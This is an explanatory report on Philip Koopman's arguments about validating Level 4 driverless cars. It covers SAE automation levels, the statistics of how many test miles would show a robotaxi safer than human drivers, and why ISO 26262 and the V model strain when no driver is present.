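# Philip Koopman on validating the safety of Level 4 driverless vehicles

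## What is a Level 4 vehicle, and what did Koopman say was hard about it?

Philip Koopman is an American safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. Since the 2010s he has argued that a car with no human driver raises engineering problems that road testing alone cannot solve. He studies how developers, regulators and others could know that such a car is safe enough for ordinary streets. Driverless cars were prototypes with an engineer behind the wheel when he began, but companies now run them as taxis, carrying paying passengers with no one in the driver's seat.

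Within stated conditions, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving and handles its own failures, with no human ready to take over. The term "Level 4" comes from SAE International, a professional society that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry.

### Who drives, and who copes when something breaks

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The levels divide up what the standard calls the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, reacting to what happens there, and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The table below simplifies the one in SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard's first edition of 2014.

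| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who copes with a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system share | Person | Person | Some conditions |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Some conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Some conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Some conditions |
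| 5 | System | System | System | All conditions a human driver could manage |

From Level 3 up, the hardware and software that together do the driving are called the automated driving system. For safety engineering, the most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 system can alert the person in the driver's seat, who is expected to take over within several seconds. A Level 4 system has no one to alert, because even a passenger sitting behind a steering wheel is allowed to sleep.

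For example, Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced pickups at Las Vegas airport's terminals on 21 October 2026, with rides to any destination inside a 24-square-mile service area. A traveller enters a hotel's address in the app and gets in. The automated driving system then does all the driving, including pulling out from the kerb, watching for pedestrians, deciding when to change lanes and braking for the lights.

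The service area is one part of the operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer designed the system to drive. Domains can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A map can keep a car inside its service area, but weather and road conditions can change during a trip, such as when rain starts or dirt covers the lane markings. SAE leaves it to the automated driving system to determine when conditions have changed too much for it to continue, so the car has to detect the limits of its own abilities while driving.

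Suppose the car now meets unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way round. It can stop and send a request to a person in a distant office, who looks through its cameras and sends back a new path. SAE calls this remote assistance rather than remote driving, because the automated driving system still steers and brakes, and must still avoid hitting anything. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, described how this worked at Cruise, then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. Its assistance staff sat in Arizona, several hundred miles from the cars they helped in San Francisco. They had no steering wheels, did not watch the driving continuously, and stepped in only when a car sent a request.

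If one of the car's computers fails, the system has to switch to a backup, turn on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and summon help. The goal is to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car therefore needs enough backup equipment to keep driving for a while after an important part fails.

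The term "minimal risk condition" is less clear than the definition suggests. SAE says it may mean only stopping in the current travel path. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objected that this makes Level 4 circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system that reliably stops the car will always achieve it, and no system will count as Level 3. Smith would judge the stop by what the rest of the vehicle and the road allowed. A car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic may have no choice but to stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane may also be the best a car can do if a collision with a deer knocks out its sensors and it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, but Smith wants this case called a failure of the automated driving system.

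Pulling out of the lane can also be the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. As Koopman recounts it, the robotaxi requested remote guidance but did not wait for an answer. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after one. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. In the redacted report Koopman worked from, the only reason Cruise's outside investigators gave for the pull-over design was to achieve a minimal risk condition.

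### Two scales with the same number

Koopman's early work uses a different definition of Level 4. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016), which set out the core of the argument, refers to "NHTSA Level 4". NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency responsible for vehicle safety, and in 2013 it published a scale of automation whose highest level was 4. In NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, a Level 4 vehicle performs all safety-critical driving functions for an entire trip. The person on board supplies a destination and never has to be ready to take the controls. In 2013, NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver ready at the controls, and the U.S. Department of Transportation gave Google's experimental car, the forerunner of Waymo's, as an example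 of Level 3.

SAE published its six-level scale the following year. The usual account, repeated in the Robocars wiki's *SAE/NHTSA Levels*, that SAE split NHTSA's top level in two is nearly right. NHTSA's 2013 definition did not distinguish a taxi confined to one city from a car that can go anywhere, so it covers both SAE Level 5 and the robotaxis of SAE Level 4. But SAE Level 4 also includes systems that handle only part of a journey, such as one that drives on the freeway and needs a person to drive the rest of the way. Those would not have met NHTSA's "entire trip" test.

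A 2026 robotaxi is Level 4 on either scale, so what Koopman and Wagner wrote about NHTSA Level 4 applies to it. But a taxi that stays inside 24 square miles of Las Vegas will encounter fewer kinds of hazards than a car that goes everywhere, so its developer has less to prove.

The paper appeared in April 2016, and the confusion ended soon afterward. That September the Department of Transportation adopted SAE's definitions in its policy guidance, as Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported. Under that guidance, manufacturers determined the level of their own systems, and NHTSA could tell them if it disagreed. From here on, this report uses "Level 4" in the SAE sense.

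Neither scale grades safety. SAE International calls its levels descriptive rather than normative, and it assigns them by the role the designers intended for the system, regardless of how well the system performs. A company that describes its car as Level 4 is promising that the car will drive without human help. Koopman has spent his career studying whether such cars can do this.

### Koopman's background

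*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), submitted to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, lists his service as a Navy submarine officer, several years in industry, and safety work on railways, chemical plants, power systems and aircraft. He was introduced to self-driving at Carnegie Mellon's NavLab project, whose car had just driven 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995 with hands off the steering wheel for 98 per cent of the way. He told the subcommittee that the industry has since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2 per cent.

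Koopman founded Edge Case Research with Michael Wagner, his co-author on the 2016 paper. The Pittsburgh company worked on the safety of autonomous systems and was named for edge cases, the rare situations that need special handling. Its work with the standards body UL led to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. Koopman is the standard's primary author. It calls for developers to write a structured argument, with evidence, that their vehicle is acceptably safe.

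He has since become more widely known as an author and a critic of the industry. By 2023 he had written two books on self-driving safety. In his testimony that July, he asked Congress to make companies follow their own industry's safety standards, publish their crash data and accept the same duty of care that a human driver owes to others. He thought the technology might mature in five years, or in twenty-five. He also said that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving was safer than human driving. That was a fair description at the time, but it needs checking against the much larger record that exists now. Waymo alone has published crash comparisons covering more than 270 million driverless miles.

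### The argument of 2016

The argument depends on the difference between verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the finished system is safe and fit for its real use. The Cruise crash shows how much the two can differ. A test engineer could simulate a side impact, watch the car pull over as the specification required, and record a pass. That would be sound verification, but checking against the specification would not raise the question of whether a car should drive off at all when it may have misjudged what it has just hit.

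Koopman and Wagner complained that developers were trying to validate their vehicles with a method that could not do so. Software testing, they wrote, is too often "simply a bug hunt". Engineers drive the car until something goes wrong, fix the fault and start driving again. This improves the car, but it addresses only failures that have already occurred. A month without failures may mean that few faults remain, or only that the test cars have not met the conditions that would expose them.

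Koopman treated a system as unsafe until its developer had made a convincing case that it was safe. This is normal in other fields of safety engineering, but the public usually judges a new car by watching it drive. Good performance by a few vehicles does not show that a fleet of millions would be safe, because the fleet would drive many more hours and encounter rarer faults. A dozen test cars would probably never reveal a fault that surfaces once in a million hours of driving. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, the same fault would surface about once a day.

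Koopman and Wagner proposed combining testing with disciplined engineering, so that every test checks a stated requirement or design decision and a pass supports a particular claim about the vehicle. The car industry already had such a process, but had developed it for cars with drivers. Koopman and Wagner named five things that make it harder to apply to a driverless car: the lack of a driver who can step in, complex requirements, algorithms that may not respond the same way twice, software that learns its behaviour from examples, and the need for systems that keep working after a component fails. They thought certifying the most advanced driving software would be very hard, but judged it "within reach" to design the rest of the vehicle so that much of the safety work could use existing methods.

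### Driverless service in late 2026

In 2016 a fleet of driverless cars was still hypothetical. By October 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, was serving 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. The forecasting firm FutureSearch used company statements and recall filings to estimate that in November the service provided over half a million trips a week with 4,488 vehicles. California accounts for most of those trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, though the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, and within a week Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company still wants 20,000 cars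 by the end of 2027, Stumpf (2026) reported in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Its fleet was covering about 6 million driverless miles a week in late November. Koopman told Congress that American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, a distance the Waymo fleet covers about every four months at its November pace.

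## How many miles would it take to prove a driverless vehicle safer than a human?

Koopman and Wagner used their hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, to argue that no test fleet could drive far enough to prove a driverless car safe. The million cars would drive a billion hours in 1,000 days. If the developer will tolerate one catastrophic computing failure across the fleet in that time, the target is one failure per billion hours. Checking that by driving alone would take at least a billion hours of testing, which a hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 1,100 years to finish. Statistical confidence would take several times as long, because the cars could complete a single billion-hour run without a failure by luck.

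This target is much stricter than matching human drivers. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Americans drive for about 3.7 million hours per road death, so one deadly failure per billion hours would be about 270 times rarer. Koopman and Wagner borrowed the standard from aviation, along with an argument that aviation engineers already knew.

### Why aircraft engineers gave up on testing alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

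Repeatedly testing and fixing software can also take impractically long to reach a very low failure rate, even if progress continues on trend. Butler and Finelli projected the trend from an earlier experiment, in which six rounds of repair cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. Each fault is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This is the statistical case against the "bug hunt" that Koopman and Wagner complained of.

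Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and using the output that most of them agree on. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, two of them will almost never fail together, so an engineer could test each program for a feasible time and multiply the failure rates. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. When the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To rule out rare joint failures, the engineer would still have to test the whole system for as long as before.

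### The zero-death calculation

Most people who ask whether driverless cars are safe have an easier target in mind, which is that the cars should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. The distance needed to show this follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of exactly k deaths in n miles is

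P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

For no deaths at all, k is zero and the formula shrinks to e^(−rn). Now suppose that a car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver. The tester wants a distance so long that this car would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so r is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. NHTSA puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which barely changes the answer.

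The 3 in the formula means that the test must be three times as long as the average distance between deaths. Human drivers cover about 92 million miles per death, and a car only as safe as they are would have a 37 per cent chance of completing a 92-million-mile test without a death. If one person dies during the test, the tester needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Passing a test at "95 per cent confidence" means that a car worse than the benchmark would have failed at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

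### What it takes to show an improvement

Kalra and Paddock made the 275-million-mile figure famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. They reached their result separately from Koopman and Wagner. Koopman noted in an April 2016 mailing-list post, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, that his paper with Wagner was ready for print before the RAND report came out.

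Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They called this a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies and shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer. To estimate it to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the normal distribution's value for that confidence level. At the human death rate, the test fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to observe that many, which would take 400 years.

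Suppose instead that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers and the tester wants to prove it. An even chance of a statistically significant result requires about 5 billion miles. An 80 per cent chance requires 11 billion miles, which would take the test fleet about 500 years. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, the test requires 215 billion miles.

| What the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
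|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a test with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A small improvement is hard to distinguish from luck, but a large one can be detected in far fewer miles. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average, so two or fewer deaths would be statistically significant. A fleet whose true death rate was 80 per cent below the human rate would have an 87 per cent chance of that result. At Waymo's pace of late November 2026, driving that far would take less than two years.

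Kalra and Paddock warned that even their figures were optimistic, because they treated the human rate as a known constant. It is an estimate, and it changes over time. In 1994, for example, Americans suffered 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The estimation error is a smaller problem than the change over time. Waymo has shown with its own airbag-crash data that once the human sample exceeds about 100 million miles, adding more human driving hardly changes the result, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of crashes in the driverless fleet.

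### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test needs about one-seventieth of the distance. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, 3/r is 3 divided by 0.00000077, or 3.9 million miles, which the RAND test fleet would drive in two months.

Peter Bishop, a safety consultant, responded to the RAND report within days. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes of every kind, and estimated that 100 cars would need only a year of ordinary driving for this. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them.

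His argument works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly, on average, as a human driver's, but they may not be. In a crash count, the Cruise collision of October 2023 would be one event whether or not the robotaxi then dragged the woman underneath it. A driverless car could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people. Injury data can therefore show early that a fleet is preventing ordinary injuries, while its death rate remains uncertain for years.

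### What the calculation assumes

All these distances depend on four assumptions: the risk per mile stays constant, one event does not make another more likely, the software does not change during the test, and the test roads resemble the roads where the car will later drive.

Driverless fleets fit none of them well. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but every robotaxi running the same software release has the same faults, so hundreds of cars may mishandle the same road layout on the same day. Risk also varies with place and weather. Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so the data contain almost no evidence about driving in snow.

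Software changes are the most awkward problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016) added in *Driving to safety*, the journal version of their study, that developers will improve their cars during a test lasting several years, and may then need to drive still more miles to prove the new version safe. Les Chambers (2025), a systems engineer, went further in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the same mailing list, arguing that a claim based on safe operating hours lapses whenever anyone changes a line of code or a neural network parameter.

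If each software release has to be judged on its own record, deaths take much longer to test than injuries. Suppose Waymo released new software every week, so that each release drove about 6 million miles. At the rates Waymo reports, its vehicles would have about 4 crashes with injuries in that week, compared with about 23 on its human benchmark. That difference is too large to be explained by chance, so one week is enough to compare injuries. A zero-death test would take 46 weeks, and Waymo would have replaced the software dozens of times by then.

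Koopman himself no longer thinks the mileage calculation is enough. When the RAND study came up on the mailing list in December 2025, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called it "a dated paper" and listed what could invalidate a conclusion that the vehicles are acceptably safe:

- Every software update may invalidate earlier experience.
- So may every change in the environment where the cars operate.
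- The human crash rate varies greatly with circumstances and is hard to pin down.
- Companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison. They might count only crashes that were mostly their car's fault, or only paid insurance claims, or set their own low-risk driving against an average that includes high-risk driving.
- A good overall rate can hide particular problems, such as negligent driving, behaviour that destroys public trust, or a shift of harm from one group of road users to another.

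More driving can reduce the problems with updates and new environments if the changes are small or the fleet is large, but it does not help with the other problems listed. A company whose cars had driven a trillion miles would still have to choose a fair human comparison and explain any case where they drove past a stopped school bus.

### Certifying a new design and judging a fleet in service

Another participant in the December discussion, the software engineer Derek Jones, called the RAND study's figure of 400 years "just silly". He questioned its assumption of only 100 cars, since a fleet of 100,000, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

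In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini (2025), a professor at the Centre for Software Reliability in London, answered that Jones had changed the question. He wrote that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could justify allowing the vehicles into mass use, not whether vehicles already in mass use had proved safe. He compared this with aviation. The American regulator can see from past statistics that most large airliners have had few accidents. But when a manufacturer presents a new type, the regulator must judge whether it will do as well or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

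Jones's arithmetic is right, but his 100,000 cars would be on public roads for all 14 years. If the design were less safe than a human driver, people would learn this from the deaths it caused. The RAND argument therefore still holds for a new company or a thoroughly redesigned car with no record of its own.

Distance has quickly become less of an obstacle for an established fleet. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman applied the 3/r rule when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that, at five to seven miles a ride, the company would need about 20 years without a death to cover 300 million miles and show that it was no worse than an average human driver. He expected the question to stay open for many years even with reasonable growth. But the service grew about tenfold, and at its November 2026 pace the fleet drives 300 million miles in 50 weeks. The driverless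 miles in Waymo's published crash comparisons already come close to the RAND figure. That distance would show that Waymo is no worse than an average human driver only if nobody had died and the many software versions used over those miles counted as one car.

Strigini agreed with Koopman that the assumptions are normally wrong, but still defended the calculation as a way to rule out exaggerated claims rather than prove sound ones. If a company's mileage would be too small to support its claim even with unchanging software on unchanging roads, the claim is certainly too strong.

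### Can evidence from before the road test reduce the mileage?

The RAND calculation assumes that the tester knows nothing about the car except how far it has driven. But engineers will have simulated the car, reviewed its design and tested its parts before it reaches a public road. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The assessor starts with a "prior", the probability of each possible death rate before the road test, and updates it with the results.

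A full prior needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody has the evidence to supply them all. When the data contain few or no deaths, an assumption made for mathematical convenience can decide the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) proposed a cautious alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 per cent confident that this car's death rate is at most one-hundredth of the human rate". The method then uses the prior least favourable to the car among all those that fit the statement.

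For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior is simple. Call the assessor's confidence θ, the engineering goal ε and the human death rate p. All of the confidence θ sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining doubt, 1 − θ, sits just above p, where the car is slightly worse than a human and hardest to catch. After n miles without a death, the two possibilities have weights of θe^(−εn) and (1 − θ)e^(−pn). To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs the weight at ε to be 19 times the other. Solving for n gives

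n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

With 90 per cent prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than humans, the formula gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. With 10 per cent confidence it gives 476 million, far more than RAND's. At 50 per cent it gives 273 million, close to the RAND figure. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no test miles.

The required distance is not very sensitive to the safety goal. A goal of 100 times safer than a human sounds extravagant, especially as human drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect robotaxi. Lowering it to five times safer, while keeping 90 per cent confidence, raises the distance from 69 million to 86 million miles. The saving in miles depends mainly on whether 90 per cent confidence is justified.

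Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from the relatively simple safety system that many designs include to monitor the main driving software and stop the car when something goes wrong. If this system avoids machine learning, engineers can verify it by established methods. The assessor would then ask how often similar systems, verified to the same standard, had proved free of dangerous faults in long use. Successful simulation would add to the confidence. For driverless cars the history of similar systems is short, so confidence as high as 90 per cent would be hard to defend today.

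A single death can also greatly increase the mileage the method requires. The statement "at most one-hundredth of the human rate" covers cars that would almost never kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence against a car being one of them. Because the method must assume the least favourable case, one death can cancel most of the benefit of the assessor's prior confidence. With the same 90 per cent prior, and the paper's assumption that no car can do better than one death per 10^15 miles, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the ordinary Poisson calculation. In a longer example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles to support a claim that required 5 billion under the RAND method.

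They applied the same reasoning to software updates and new cities, and found a middle way between ignoring a change and repeating all the testing. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death, which would take Waymo's fleet about three weeks. A longer record without a death for the old version can reduce that requirement to zero. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, the requirement rises to 170 million miles, more than the old version needed.

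So before each release, the developer has to show that the change has almost certainly not made the car less safe. The developer can't show this with miles driven on the old software, so the evidence has to come from how engineers specify, build and check the car.

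## Why does the usual car-safety process break down without a driver?

Car makers already produce that kind of evidence for cars with drivers by following a development process called the V model and grading each possible fault under a safety standard, ISO 26262.

### The V model and the safety grades

The V model is named after the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left side, writing requirements for the whole car and breaking them into specifications for each system, component and piece of software. Programmers write the code at the bottom. Testers then work up the right side, checking each piece against the specification drawn opposite it, from single software modules to the finished car. Every test is therefore paired with a written requirement, and no requirement goes untested. If a brake controller stops the car too slowly, engineers can work back down the V to find the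 part that broke its specification, or the specification that was wrong.

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, applies this plan to faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways a fault could hurt someone and rate each on three scales. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) set out the scales as follows.

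| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Not listed | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
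| 4 | Not used | High probability | Not used |

Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the people involved could still prevent the harm.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. If no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM, for quality management, which means the maker's ordinary quality control is enough.

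For software, an ASIL is a set of required working methods, not a measured failure rate. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that engineers have no widely accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, so they rely on methods that worked in past projects and apply more demanding ones at higher ASILs.

### One fault, rated twice

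Suppose a fault in a lane-keeping system makes a car drift gently towards oncoming traffic. A head-on collision could kill someone, so the severity is S3. The car spends much of its time on two-way roads, so the exposure is E4. An attentive driver only has to turn the wheel back, which makes the fault simply controllable.

| | Attentive driver | Nobody at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
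| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Grade | ASIL B | ASIL D |

The software and the road are the same in both columns. The grade rises by two steps only because there is no driver to correct the drift.

A driver can also keep a fault out of the ASIL grades. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm rated a fault in which a hands-off driving feature switches on by mistake on a road near a motorway. With a supervising driver, they gave it S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so it needed only ordinary quality control. At C3 the total would be 7, or ASIL A.

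In slides that accompanied their paper, Koopman and Wagner asked whether C3 was severe enough or the scale needed a new class, C4. They also asked whether a passenger would be awake to press an emergency stop button, and how much credit a developer could claim for the button. ISO 26262 also lets engineers count what other road users can do to avoid harm, so a robotaxi could get a better rating because pedestrians can move out of its way.

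Developers who have built such systems agree that the old method no longer works. Werling and colleagues describe the safety process for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They explain that engineers can divide the problem in two for an ordinary lane-keeping system. A sudden violent turn of the wheel is uncontrollable and rates ASIL D, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents it without cameras. The driver corrects gentle drifting, and engineers can show by road testing that it happens no more than, say, once in 1,000 hours.

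One lane drift every 1,000 hours would be far too many without a driver to steer the car back. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 6 million miles a week take about 240,000 hours, so its cars would drift out of their lanes about 240 times a week. Preventing this requires cameras and other sensors, and software to interpret their data. The parts of the car that engineers find hardest to specify and test must therefore meet the strictest safety requirements.

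### The computer has to handle every exception

Drivers correct faults, but they also deal with whatever the designers left out, such as a police officer's hand signals, a flooded street or an unfamiliar engine noise. In a conventional car, designers can often meet their duty by giving the driver a warning light. Koopman and Wagner argued that in a driverless car the computer becomes the main handler of exceptions, including faults, malfunctions and conditions outside its specification.

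Koopman and Widen (2024) describe later examples involving robotaxis in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. One robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, disregarded the back half and drove into it. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. When a concert crowd overloaded the mobile phone network, a group of robotaxis stopped on a street that had nothing to do with the concert. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all these kinds of mistakes too, but argue that the developer now has to prevent them.

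Recognising that it has left its operational design domain is especially hard for the car. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the detector for this may itself depend on machine learning, in which case it will also make mistakes. Heavy fog, for example, could exceed the car's limits and also prevent the car from detecting the problem.

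Newer software has made some exceptions easier to handle. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driver who sees a large building on fire a few blocks ahead and takes another route, while a robotaxi drives on and gets in the way of the fire engines. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear. Waymo uses a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to several jobs. The part that combines vision with language draws on the general knowledge in Google's Gemini and can prompt the car to turn round.

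That is an advance on 2016, when engineers would have had to foresee the burning vehicle. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also says that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive alone, so they only give hints to a faster system. General knowledge lets the car respond sensibly to more surprises, but it does not give engineers a list of those the car can handle.

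### Nobody can write down all the requirements

Koopman and Wagner's paper listed many things that a driverless car's requirements would have to cover, including floods, smoke, tornadoes, cars driving the wrong way on a divided highway, stolen traffic signs, deer, armadillos and "the occasional plague of locusts". The list also included local customs. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left often goes first when the light turns green, ahead of oncoming traffic, and residents reserve parking spaces with chairs.

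Such a list is hard to turn into a specification. For example, "Stop at every stop sign" is easy to write and test, but if a sign has been stolen, a driver may still work out from the junction's layout, the markings or the behaviour of other cars that they need to stop. An engineer writing this as a rule has to decide how much evidence is enough and what the car should do when the evidence conflicts.

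Tests on the right side of the V cannot make up for requirements missing from the left. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and covers only departures from it. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example. If nobody has required the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and the process produces no safety measure against it. The intended behaviour can also be unsafe. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of a driving automation system whose developer had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers gaps in the specification, but engineers still have to find them.

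BMW's engineers shortened their list of hazards by starting from harm instead of its causes. Rain makes late braking more likely, but it does not change the kind of collision that late braking leads to, so they can leave rain out of the first list. They also argue for limiting the product's scope when a hazard looks too hard to control. Their example traffic-jam system does not operate in rain or at roadworks. Even for a system this limited, Werling and colleagues know of no method that can be said to find every hazard.

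Many developers now avoid writing the rules at all. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, trace a shift from separate, rule-based modules to end-to-end models, which learn to turn raw sensor data directly into driving actions. Their examples include recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. If enough drivers in the training data let an oncoming car make a Pittsburgh left, the model may learn to do the same even though no one described the custom to it.

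End-to-end learning makes the car easier to build, but a tester still needs to know what the car should do. The model may copy a local driving custom in a city where nobody expects it, or roll through stop signs as many people do. The National Academies suggest dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each. Engineers would then have to write much of the specification that end-to-end learning had let them skip.

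### A test may not give the same result twice

The V model also assumes that passing a test once is good evidence that the car will pass it again. This works for ordinary software, which usually gives the same output for the same input, but Koopman and Wagner pointed out that it often fails for robots. Some planning programs generate many possible paths at random and choose the one with the best score. Small differences in light or timing can also change what the perception software detects.

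A car that mishandles a certain junction once in every 20 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of passing a single test and a 77 per cent chance of passing five in a row. By the same arithmetic as in the mileage problem, testers need about 3,000 passes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They also have to create the right situation each time. Koopman and Wagner wrote that it could take significant effort to "trick" a robot into showing the behaviour that they wanted to test.

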